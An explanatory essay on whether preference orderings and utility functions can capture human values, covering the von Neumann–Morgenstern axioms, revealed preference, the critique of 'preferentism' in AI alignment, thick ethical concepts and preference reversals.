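# Can preferences and utility functions capture human values?

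## What does it mean to represent values with preferences and utility?

A preference relation orders options by recording, for pairs of options, which one an agent prefers or whether the agent is indifferent between them. A utility function assigns real numbers to options so that a preferred option always gets the higher number. Economists use both to explain and predict people's choices, and decision theorists use them to work out what a rational person would choose under uncertainty. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably act in accordance with human values, have adopted both tools and often use them to stand in for those values. Philosophers doubt, for two separate reasons, that preferences and utility functions can stand in for values.

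### Orderings and the numbers that describe them

Decision theorists usually start from weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent either prefers A to B or is indifferent between them. They then say that the agent strictly prefers A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and that she is indifferent when both hold. If neither holds, she has a preferential gap, meaning that she neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them. The completeness axiom rules out such gaps by requiring that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

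Suppose someone has two job offers. Job A is secure and dull, and job B is precarious and creative. A scores 8 for security and 3 for creativity, while B scores 4 for security and 7 for creativity. Neither job scores higher on both, so her preference also depends on how much weight she gives each. If she weights them equally, each job totals 11 and she is indifferent. If she gives security more than half the weight, she prefers A; if less, she prefers B. A person with a fixed weight can rank every pair of jobs that differ only in these two respects. Much of the dispute is about whether people have such weights and whether they should.

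The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive (if A is at least as good as B to her, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this with a sheet of lined paper. Jill writes down every alternative, putting those she prefers on higher rows and those between which she is indifferent on the same row. Every alternative has a row because her preferences are complete, and none belongs on two rows because they are transitive. She can then number the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers.

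This is ordinal utility, which represents only the order of the options. Numbering two rows 1 and 2 gives the same information as numbering them 1 and 1,000. So it makes no sense to average ordinal utilities. An even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But Jill could have written 10 instead of 5 without changing her preferences, and then the second gamble would average 5 and look better.

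### How to measure a utility

Cardinal utility represents the distances between options as well as their order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, saw that we can measure these distances by asking about lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with holidays. If you like Amsterdam least, Cardiff best, and Bangkok somewhere in between, we can set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1. We then compare Bangkok for certain with a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until you find the two equally good. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, because the lottery's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If a slim chance of Cardiff were enough to match Bangkok, Bangkok's utility would be only slightly above Amsterdam's.

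The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff is at 5, Bangkok is at 4, still three quarters of the way up. Utility is like temperature in this way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units but agree on which of two differences is larger. The scale also applies to only one agent. Two people can have identical preferences over the three cities and all the lotteries between them, even if one thinks Cardiff is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad of the three.

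The same method would assign a number to job A. If an ideal job, both safe and creative, counts as 1 and unemployment counts as 0, A's number is the chance of the ideal job that makes a gamble between the ideal job and unemployment exactly as good as A. This assumes that such a chance exists. If there is a whole range of chances at which the job-seeker prefers neither the gamble nor A, but is not indifferent between them, the method gives no single number.

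### The four axioms

Why should anyone value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered by going back to the preferences themselves and listing four conditions on them:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B to her, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
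- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B to her, then putting A in the place of B in any lottery, with the chances unchanged, never makes that lottery worse.

They proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if she can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function, and that this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The alignment researcher Abram Demski lists the same four conditions for readers in that field.

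Some of the axioms are easier to defend than others. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap, and will end up with what she started with, minus the fees. Continuity looks doubtful when the bad outcome is death, since few people think they would risk their lives for $10 at any odds. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

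The economist Maurice Allais introduced a famous counterexample to independence in the early 1950s. In one version, many people prefer a guaranteed $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. These preferences violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option. But this dispute is about risk, and one could settle it either way without learning much about kindness or creative work. Completeness is the axiom that matters most for whether a utility function can capture what people value.

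### Described by a utility, not driven by one

In the theorem, utility is a numerical representation of an agent's preferences, not a quantity in the mind that people act to increase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that economists once did think of utility as an amount of pleasure, and held that a person prefers X to Y because X yields more of it. Around the turn of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should make do with orderings. When von Neumann and Morgenstern brought back numbers with meaningful distances between them, they derived them from preferences, so X now gets the higher number because the agent prefers it.

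The theorem shows only that an agent who meets the axioms can be described by a utility function. Jill may choose a banana over an apple because she is hungry or because apples hurt her teeth. The banana's utility is the same in either case, and it is not the reason she chose it.

Some philosophers want utility to represent more than preferences. Elliott's (2026) *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes two views of probabilities, the other half of expected utility theory. Constructivists treat probabilities as a summary of patterns in preferences, which they take to be basic. Realists think probabilities represent a real psychological quantity that helps cause the preferences. The same distinction can apply to utilities. Satisfying the axioms doesn't show which view is right, because an agent could satisfy them with preferences quite disconnected from her actual desires,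 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* observes. The same entry grants that real desires may best explain why someone's preferences fit the formula so well. That is a reasonable assumption about many people, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Three readings of "preference"

If utility only summarizes preferences, what it represents depends on what a preference is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "preference": a disposition to choose one option over another, a subjective feeling of liking one more than the other, and an all-things-considered judgment in favour of one.

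These senses of "preference" can easily differ. In an example from *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Bonnie would enjoy a night out with her friends but stays at home because she has promised to babysit. In everyday speech, she preferred to go out but did her duty. An economist would say that she preferred to stay in, because preference in the economist's sense covers everything she considers relevant, including promises. For the job-seeker, all three senses could differ. She might like the thought of job B more, be disposed to sign for job A when the deadline comes, and have no settled judgment that either is better.

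The first reading descends from the theory of revealed preference, which began in 1938 when the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices to rid economics of unobservable mental states. If Mimi picks x when she could have had y, she reveals that she prefers x or is indifferent. Her choices are consistent if, once she has picked x over y, she never picks only y from a set that contains both. If they are consistent, we can construct a complete and transitive ordering from them.

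Choices are evidence of preferences only when combined with assumptions about what the chooser believes. The standard counterexample to Samuelson's definition is Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison when he could have eloped with her. The definition implies that he preferred death to eloping, but he took the poison because he falsely believed she was dead.

Revealed preference has another drawback, which is worse for this question. It defines preferences by choices, and people always do something, even if they only let a deadline pass, so every preference relation is complete by definition. If the job-seeker flips a coin and takes job A, this view implies that she ranks A at least as high as B, and we can't even state the claim that she might have had a preferential gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take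 preferences to be judgments that explain choices, rather than the choices themselves. On that view, we can at least ask whether people always have such a judgment.

### Why the approach attracts people

Researchers can infer a person's preferences from what the person buys or which of two answers they say they like better, but they cannot directly observe the person's conception of a good life. Both kinds of evidence also depend on the person's beliefs, though economists and engineers can often accept that limitation.

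Utility functions are also compact. A thousand options form 499,500 pairs, and a utility function replaces that list of comparisons with a thousand numbers. If it calculates utility from features of the options, such as the security and creativity of a job, it also ranks options that nobody has yet compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize the approach, agree that a bare list of comparisons would take up enormous space and give little guidance in a new situation. They think any practical replacement for utility functions must also be compact.

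The theory also sets conditions only on how preferences fit together, without prescribing any aims. A man who would rather eat mouse droppings than carrots violates none of these conditions, unless he also prefers to be healthy. Preferences can be unselfish too, though people often suppose the theory assumes otherwise. A utility function can rank an honest outcome above a profitable one if the agent does. This is a relief for an economist who advises a divided public, or an engineer who builds a system for millions of strangers, because neither has to say what people should want.

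### Preferentism in AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the alignment version of this outlook preferentism, a name they borrowed from the philosophy of welfare. It holds that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI systems should be aligned with those preferences. They break it into four theses. The descriptive thesis is that humans approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. The normative thesis is that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and that engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard. The other two theses are about alignment. A system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and a system that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

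They call this a cluster of views rather than a single theory, and they claim that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the four. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's comparisons between outputs, usually through a reward model that gives each output a single score.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. The reviewers based their study design partly on the critique of preferentism, so they were not neutral, but it is fairly easy to check whether a paper defines its central term. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives an example of the substitution, in which fairness might become a preference for outputs that avoid offensive stereotypes.

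Doubts about whether preferences and utilities can capture human values apply mainly to the descriptive thesis. They also apply to the normative thesis's claim that rationality requires complete preferences, and to the claim that serving a single person means aiming at that person's preferences. Adding up the preferences of many people is a separate problem that would remain even if each person's utility function were perfect.

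One objection is that values such as kindness and honesty are thick concepts, which describe as well as evaluate, and that a bare ranking omits the description. The other is that some options are incommensurable, neither better than one another nor equally good, so that no single number for each can rank them faithfully. (If a slightly better salary for job A still fails to make it better than job B, the two were not equal to begin with.)

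Either objection could hold without the other. Suppose the job-seeker has an exact rate of exchange between security and creativity and can rank every job in the world. A utility function would represent her preferences perfectly, but nobody could learn from it what she means by creative work. Now suppose an agent cares only about years of life and ounces of gold, and has no settled rate of exchange between them. A ranking would leave out no rich concept here, but no utility function fits the agent's preferences, because they have gaps. Mathematics that allows for gaps might still describe those preferences well. The objection from thick concepts would apply to any ordering, complete or not.

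## What are thick concepts?

Thick concepts, such as cruel, honest and kind, both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls a remark cruel condemns it and also tells us that it hurt somebody and that the speaker wanted this or didn't care. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and preferable, have little or no descriptive content. If she had only called the remark bad, we wouldn't know whether it was cruel, false or badly timed.

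Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concepts" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he seems to have taken the word "thick" from "thick description", which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz adapted. A thick description of human activity includes people's purposes and the local significance of what they do. Thick descriptions needn't be evaluative, but Williams's thick concepts are. He held that the world guides our use of them and that they also guide action. For example, whether a remark is cruel depends on what happened, and the fact that a remark would be cruel is often a reason not to make it. He thought thin concepts, such as good, only guide action. Moral realists disagree because they think there are facts about what is good.

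No definition of thickness satisfies everyone, and it may come in degrees. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Debbie Roberts, 2011) suggests measuring it by how narrowly a concept restricts what it can apply to. Almost anything can be good, perhaps only actions can be right, and only something sensitive to other people's concerns can be tactful.

### Cruel, courageous and tactful

Whether an act is cruel depends on more than how much suffering it causes. *From thick to thin* (Elstein and Hurka, 2009) discusses two examples from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain, but they weren't normally being cruel. And someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop her from fulfilling her talent may be extremely cruel even if she never feels any pain. A definition of cruelty can exclude the surgeons by requiring that a cruel person causes pain because he wants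 it or because he doesn't care. The second case is harder to cover, because to count it as cruel we have to regard a wasted talent as a serious harm, which is already an evaluation.

Courage involves accepting harm or the risk of it, but so does foolhardiness. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous, but a man who resists a robber's demand for "a nickel or your life" is foolhardy, because a nickel isn't worth dying for. So we can't tell courage from foolhardiness without some view about what is worth a risk, and people who disagree about that will disagree about who is courageous. Elstein and Hurka imagine an employee who sacrifices her career to make a purely symbolic protest against her company's wrongdoing. People who think symbolic acts have value in themselves may call her courageous, while people who care only about results will call her foolhardy.

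Tact is even harder to define. Roberts points out that it can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, and also tactful to stay and draw attention to yourself. Tactful people are usually polite, but it may be tactful to interrupt someone rudely if you can see he is about to blunder. All these acts show concern for other people's feelings. But loudly asking a grieving colleague, in front of the whole office, how she is bearing up also shows concern, and it is tactless.

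### Description plus approval

The simplest theory of thick concepts comes from R. M. Hare and Charles Stevenson in the mid-twentieth century. On their view, an act is tactful if it has some neutral feature T and is good because it has T. The "because" matters, since an act might have T and be good for some unrelated reason. The theory fits slurs quite well. "Kraut" means German, with contempt for Germans added, and anyone who knows who is German knows whom the word picks out. Hare also held that moral judgments are universalizable. If I call one thing good because it has T, consistency requires me to call everything with T good. So T alone determines where the word "tactful" applies.

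This theory attracts philosophers who want to keep facts and values apart, because it assigns the facts to one component and the approval to the other. Non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgments express attitudes rather than beliefs, need some separation of this kind. Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, added that we also need it to criticize people's concepts. For example, some men call adult women "cute" and admire them for seeming childlike and unthreatening. Blackburn thought we could object to this only if we could separate the childlike appearance from the admiration. His claim seems too strong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who denies that the concept splits neatly can still agree that "cute" has to do with a childlike appearance, and argue that looking childlike doesn't make it fitting to admire an adult.

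### McDowell's disentangling argument

John McDowell attacked the two-part theory in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). He asked whether someone outside a community could learn to use one of its words for a virtue. With the word "chaste" as the example, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that "chaste" combines a neutral description with approval, and that the description alone settles which people and acts are chaste.
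2. Then an outsider could learn the description and apply the word to new cases as reliably as the community does, without any idea of why its members admire chastity.
3. But no outsider could do that.
4. So "chaste" does not combine a neutral description of this kind with approval.

The outsider doesn't have to share the admiration. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains that Williams, who endorsed the argument, thought an anthropologist could learn a word like "chaste" if she grasped its point in imagination. The argument is about someone who doesn't try to do that and looks only for neutral features that chaste people share.

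Many people on both sides accept step 3, so most of the dispute is about what follows from it. Elstein and Hurka, who think we can split thick concepts, call the step compelling and accept it for the important ones. Part of the evidence for it is that people have tried to replace thick words with neutral descriptions and have done badly. We would struggle to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common without relying on our understanding of cruelty.

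### Shapelessness

McDowell also suggested that the outsider would fail because there may be no neutral pattern for him to find. Philosophers call a concept shapeless if the things it applies to have nothing in common that we could pick out in non-evaluative terms. Tactful acts have their tactfulness in common, but you can see this only if you have the concept of tact.

Tactful acts may share no neutral pattern, even though values supervene on other facts. Supervenience means that two situations can't differ in value without differing in some other way too. If your interruption was tactful and mine was not, there must have been some further difference between them. McDowell accepted this, but he pointed out that it guarantees only some difference between each tactful act and each tactless one, and that difference could vary from pair to pair. We could describe a thousand tactful acts in neutral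 terms and still be unable to identify the next one. Coining a neutral word for all tactful acts wouldn't help, because people might be able to learn the new word only by first learning "tactful".

Ordinary concepts can also be shapeless at some lower level. Roberts mentions the concept animal, which may have no shape in terms of the more basic features that make something an animal. Animals still share the non-evaluative feature of being animals. McDowell claims that instances of tact or courage share nothing like this at any non-evaluative level.

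Roberts argues that philosophers have often misread him. They take him to have shown that nobody can analyse thick concepts into thin ones plus description. In fact he was writing about evaluation in general, and if he was right, good and bad are shapeless too. So anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducible has to defend several further claims:

- *Holism.* A feature that makes one act tactful may make no difference to another, and may make a third tactless.
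- *Particularism.* The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines this as the view that an action's moral status depends on its features in their context, and not at all on moral principles. For tact it implies that no true and useful principles tell us what tactful acts must be like.
- *Evaluation without thin evaluation.* To call an act tactful is to evaluate it, but not by calling it good in some way. Tact might be good in one case and bad in another.

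The last of these is the most surprising, because most people assume that courage is always good in some respect and cruelty always bad. It also raises the question of what makes "tactful" evaluative at all. Roberts suggests that part of the answer may be that people can argue about what is tactful and can't settle the argument by stipulating a definition.

Shapelessness also weakens supervenience. If tact is shapeless, two acts might have exactly the same neutral features, yet only one be tactful because of something in the surroundings. To be sure that both were tactful, we would have to know that the entire worlds around them were alike. Roberts accepts this. She also grants that there is no conclusive argument for shapelessness, though she thinks there is none against it either.

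### Better ways to split a thick concept

McDowell's argument works against Hare, whose neutral description settles exactly where a thick word applies. Other philosophers have proposed analyses in which it doesn't.

Blackburn asks us to imagine people who say "fat" with a sneer. They may not sneer at Luciano Pavarotti, because they admire him so much in other ways. Everyone they sneer at is fat, but an outsider who knows who is fat still can't predict the sneers. Roberts points out that this is true only if nobody can list in advance everything that might excuse a person from the sneer. Otherwise the outsider could use the list to predict who gets sneered at.

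Elstein and Hurka analyse thick concepts in two ways. In the first, the description specifies only what kind of feature to look for. They analyse a just distribution as one that is good because of some features it has as a distribution, without specifying which. An egalitarian thinks the relevant feature is equality, while someone else thinks it is that people get what they deserve. They can share a concept of justice and disagree about which distributions are just. But somebody who calls a distribution "just" on the grounds that generous people brought it about is misusing the word.

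The second pattern puts a further evaluation inside the description. Elstein and Hurka suggest, roughly, that an act is courageous if the agent accepts harm or the risk of harm for the sake of goods that outweigh it, and if the act is good for that reason. A purely neutral observer couldn't apply this definition, as McDowell said, because it requires knowing which goals are good. But the analysis uses only description and the thin concepts good and evil. Cruelty can be analyzed similarly. If it means causing some evil, not necessarily pain, out of desire for it or indifference to it, then the definition covers Putnam's case of the wasted talent.

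In an earlier analysis of the first kind, Allan Gibbard said that "lewd" doesn't have enough descriptive meaning to determine what is lewd. Jonathan Dancy objected that any amount of descriptive meaning could be the whole meaning of some word. Elstein and Hurka agree, but they say that word would differ in meaning from the thick term. The descriptive part of "distributively just" applies to all distributions, and we have to evaluate them to find the just ones.

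A defender of irreducible concepts might also object to Elstein and Hurka that we can tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters for integrity only by first judging who has integrity. Elstein and Hurka find this implausible because it would mean we could know that a goal was good enough for courage and for benevolence, and even good enough that we ought to help people pursue it, and still not know whether sticking to it showed integrity. They think the worth of Greek civilization made the Spartans' stand courageous.

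These replies show that McDowell's argument doesn't refute every reductive view, but they don't show that any such view is true. Elstein and Hurka call their own analyses sketches. Other attempts have problems with the details. Brent Kyle suggests that to be kind is to be good to someone as an end, and that to be courageous is to be true to a good cause despite risk. The first definition sounds about right, but the second also fits many reckless people.

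Roberts adds that a reductive view could be compatible even with shapelessness. The goodness of tactful acts might depend on neutral features that follow no pattern, and "tactful" might still mean "good in virtue of some such features". Elstein and Hurka similarly argue that if no principles specify what is good, and we define courage partly in terms of good goals, then no principles will specify exactly what is courageous either.

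### Is the approval part of the meaning?

Elstein and Hurka's analyses include approval or disapproval in a thick word's meaning. Blackburn and Pekka Väyrynen deny that it belongs there. Väyrynen thinks that speakers usually take the evaluation for granted, and that listeners pick it up because they know how people normally use the word.

His best evidence comes from words such as "chaste" and "lewd", since many people reject the sexual morality behind them. Those people are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", but also to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or ask "Is Isolde chaste?" If approval were part of what speakers assert when they call someone chaste, it should disappear from the denial and the question, because neither asserts that Isolde is chaste. The approval is more like the assumption behind "I don't regret joining the party", which suggests that the speaker did join. Speakers can also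 set the evaluation aside. Someone could complain that a carnival was fun but not lewd, and hope that it will be lewd next year, without condemning lewdness.

On the other hand, it sounds contradictory to say that making fun of an insecure person is cruel but not bad in any way for being cruel. In a 2021 study, Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter found that people reject such direct denials. Väyrynen can reply that something everyone assumes is often hard to take back, even when it isn't part of a word's meaning. Kyle, who thinks the evaluation is part of the meaning, explains the evidence about "chaste" differently. In his view, someone who rejects the associated morality thinks that nobody is chaste, so she won't ask a question that suggests Isolde might be. She also avoids saying "Isolde isn't chaste" because it suggests that Isolde is unchaste. His explanation needs two mechanisms and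 Väyrynen's needs one, but that hardly decides between them, especially since people's intuitions about the carnival may differ.

Väyrynen's view concerns only the overall approval or disapproval that a word conveys. On this view, a word's meaning may still include other evaluations. "Courageous" could mean, in part, accepting a risk for the sake of something good, without also meaning that it is good to do so.

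### Could anyone learn a shapeless concept?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (first published in 2000). They begin with the way descriptions change our moral judgments. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. Then we hear that she had to break it to save a life, and decide that she acted rightly. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first judgment.

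We learn to make such judgments from a finite number of examples, but we can then judge any number of new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith infer that the examples must follow some descriptive pattern. If right acts had nothing descriptive in common, we could not have learned from past cases how to judge new ones. We may be unable to state the pattern, just as most people can't state the grammar of their own language. The same argument would apply to tact.

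McDowell's defenders can answer that the pattern learners pick up is evaluative. A child learns what tactful acts have in common by coming to care about what tactful people care about. This fits McDowell's use of Wittgenstein's ideas about following rules, which Croom discusses in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. Any finite list of examples can be continued in many ways, and people who share a practice find one of them natural. Jackson and his colleagues also argue that shapelessness would violate the principle that concepts apply to things because of how those things are. Tsu (2013) replies in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that this argument gives no compelling reason to reject shapelessness.

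The argument from learning seems to show that if a child's judgments about tact are at all consistent, some enormously complicated description would predict them, since she has to apply whatever she knows about tact to what she sees and hears. But that description might just describe how she judges, mistakes included, so it doesn't follow that it fits all and only the acts that really are tactful. Nor does it follow that an outsider could understand it.

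### What this means for representing values

The job-seeker in the previous section scored each job on security and on creativity, then multiplied each score by a weight. If Hare is right, we can treat every thick concept the same way. We could measure how much of the neutral feature T an act has and give T a positive weight, and this would capture everything we mean by "tactful".

On Elstein and Hurka's view we could still write the concept down, but a single weight wouldn't be enough. To score an act for courage, we would first have to know how good its goal was and how bad the harm was. In their example of nepotism, a parent counts her child's happiness twenty times as much as a stranger's. Someone who thinks it should count ten times as much will call her nepotistic, but someone who thinks it should count thirty times as much won't. People have to decide how much a child's happiness should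 count before they can say which acts are nepotistic, so they can't finish the description first and add the values afterwards. This isn't circular, because they can make that decision without using the concept of nepotism.

On Blackburn's view, the weight would have to change with the rest of the case, and there would be no complete list of what changes it. If Väyrynen is right, the overall weight isn't part of the term's meaning. Two people could agree that Isolde is chaste and give her chastity opposite weights, so we would have to record each person's attitude separately.

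If thick concepts are irreducible in Roberts's sense, a utility function has no neutral feature to weight in their place. We could still include tactfulness itself as a quantity, but someone who already understood tact would have to supply the scores, and its weight might be positive in one case and negative in the next. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a learner could in principle work out how to score tactfulness from examples, even though nobody could write down the rule.

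## What does a preference ordering leave out?

Someone who ranks one job above another usually has a reason. The work is creative, say, or the manager seems kind. According to the omission argument, a preference ordering leaves such reasons out, so anyone who knows only the ordering doesn't know what the person values. We can set the argument out in steps:

1. To know what somebody values, we have to know what she takes to count for and against her options.
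2. Two people can rank the same options in the same order although different things count with them.
3. So the order doesn't tell us what counts with either of them.
4. A utility function that represents the order doesn't tell us either. If we measure it with lotteries, we learn how strongly people prefer things, but still not why.
5. So neither a preference ordering nor a utility function adequately represents what people value.

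*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a preference can come from conviction, addiction, social pressure or a passing fad, and that it looks the same in each case. If a woman puts her career ahead of her relationships, we can't tell from her choices whether she is ambitious or is giving in to other people's expectations. The paper also objects that an ordering leaves out the reasons for a preference. It can rank honesty above profit, but it can't show that she values honesty because it enables trust, or that she looks after her health to be there for her children.

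The loss is more serious when people disagree. One group thinks free speech matters because it helps people find the truth. Another wants limits on harmful speech because it puts dignity and safety first. They could argue about this, and some might change their minds. But if we record only that the first group ranks free speech above content moderation and the second ranks them the other way round, their disagreement looks like one over ice cream flavours. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this loss to the concept of preference itself, which they call a thin concept.

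### Four options and a fifth

Suppose Nora and Felix work in different offices, and each has a colleague called Sam who has made a bad mistake in a client report. It is six in the evening. The table lists each person's options, with a rough score for how much each would help Sam and the chance that Nora or Felix would share the blame.

| Option | Good done to Sam | Chance of blame |
|---|---|---|
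| A. Stay until the report is right | 3 | 5% |
| B. Stay for an hour | 2 | 20% |
| C. Go home and offer to help tomorrow | 1 | 40% |
| D. Go home without a word | 0 | 60% |
| E. Go home and send the manager proof that only Sam was at fault | −2 | 0% |

Before they think of E, Nora and Felix both rank A first, then B, C and D. Nora is motivated by loyalty and looks only at the middle column, while Felix is afraid of blame and looks only at the last column. When E occurs to them, Nora ranks it last, below going home without a word, and Felix ranks it first.

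The utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent both of them perfectly well on the first four options. They give no hint of where E belongs. Nor would it help to calculate utility from the two columns, as one might for the job-seeker's security and creativity. Any positive weight on Sam's good, combined with any positive weight on avoiding blame, produces the order A, B, C, D, and so does either weight by itself. We could watch Nora and Felix choose among these four options for years and still be unable to tell them apart. (Reward models can go wrong in the same way when they score outputs unlike any that people have compared.)

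The obvious reply for a preferentist is to ask about E. The argument's second step is true of short lists, but the axioms of utility theory concern an ordering of everything the agent might face, and Nora's complete ordering differs from Felix's. So the interesting claim would be that two people could rank every possible option alike and still value different things.

The example of honesty doesn't support that claim. Someone who values honesty only because it enables trust should see no point in telling the truth to a stranger on a train who would never discover a lie and whom she will never meet again. Someone who values honesty for its own sake would rather tell him the truth. Their complete orderings differ in this case and many like it, and from enough such cases we could work out why each of them is honest. Edelman and colleagues come close to granting this when they write that orderings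 can't hold such relationships "without impractically large state spaces". That is a serious practical objection, since nobody has ever written down a complete ordering, but it is weaker than the claim that an ordering can't contain the information.

Other reasons are harder to recover from preferences. One person may value family life as part of a flourishing life, while another values it for itself and has no view about flourishing. If family life really is part of flourishing, every option that includes family life also includes that part of flourishing, so the two people could always make the same choices. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) makes a similar point about ethics. It represents a moral theory by which properties matter and how they matter, and describes an "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", meaning that two theories can agree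 about which acts are permissible and disagree about why.

So the second step holds even for complete orderings, though it covers fewer cases than critics usually suggest. Whether the remaining differences matter depends on what we want the ordering for. They don't affect what people choose now, but they could greatly affect what would change someone's mind and whether we should regard the change as an improvement. Edelman and colleagues mention the rejection of slavery, which would appear in a bare record of orderings as just another shift in what people prefer.

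### Sympathy, commitment and love

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen made the best-known case that one preference ordering isn't enough. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. If you try to stop other people from being tortured, you act from sympathy when knowing about the torture makes you ill, and from commitment when it doesn't make you feel any worse off but you think it is wrong.

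He illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken, and the first says the small one, of course. The second boy replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one.

If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would enjoy seeing his friend eat the large one, then the second boy is right that his friend has lost nothing. But the first boy's annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to good manners, which he expected his friend to share. He would have made the same choice in either case, so we need to know his reason to understand why he is angry. Peacock, who thinks that interpreters have often misunderstood Sen, argues that sympathy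 and commitment really differ in the reason that motivates the act, not in whether the agent expects to be better off.

*Rational Fools* proposes replacing a single ranking with a structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. A man might rank his options once by self-interest, again with his sympathies included, and a third time by his moral views. His metaranking orders these three rankings by how much he would like to act on each. This would help describe addiction, because a smoker could prefer smoking to abstaining and still place that ranking very low in his metaranking. But a metaranking is also an ordering, so it too leaves out the reasons behind it. Two men may both put their moral ranking at the top, one because he cares about other people and the other because he wants to think well of himself.

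Elizabeth Anderson raised a more fundamental objection in the 1990s. She argued that we should value different goods in different ways, not just to different degrees. We love our friends, respect strangers, admire a great performance and use a hammer. Each way of valuing has its own standards for how we should feel, what we should notice and what we should do. She also thought that we care about outcomes mostly because we care about the people, animals and things they affect. If she is right, an ordering of outcomes leaves out most of the reason we care about them.

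Suppose a man would refuse £5,000 for either his dog or his car. If the car is stolen, an identical one will make up for the loss, but an identical dog won't. A preferentist can add these replacements to the list of options and record that the man wants this particular dog. This captures a good deal, but it leaves out his grief when the dog dies, because grief is not a choice between options. Anderson would count that grief as part of loving the dog. A preferentist can ignore it if she only wants to know what the man would choose, but not if she claims to represent what he values.

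### Preferences that depend on the question

So far we have supposed that people have an ordering, whatever it leaves out. Psychologists who study how people construct preferences doubt even this. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between pairs of bets with almost equal expected values. A typical pair looked like this:

- The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
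- The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Later the students considered each bet separately and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Many who had chosen the safe bet now asked a higher price for the long shot. Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 (73%) did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

A person's choices and selling prices don't always fit into one preference ordering. Suppose a student chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but would sell the safe bet for $3 and the long shot for $5. If those prices show what each bet is worth to her, and she prefers $5 to $3, then she should prefer the long shot, which contradicts her choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers who staked their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried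 to eliminate the pattern with better incentives, but it persisted.

The usual explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough, while people who choose pay more attention to the chance of winning. In both cases, they work out an answer from things they care about, but they weigh those things differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that to know what somebody would endorse in a new situation, we should study the reasons she uses to construct her preferences.

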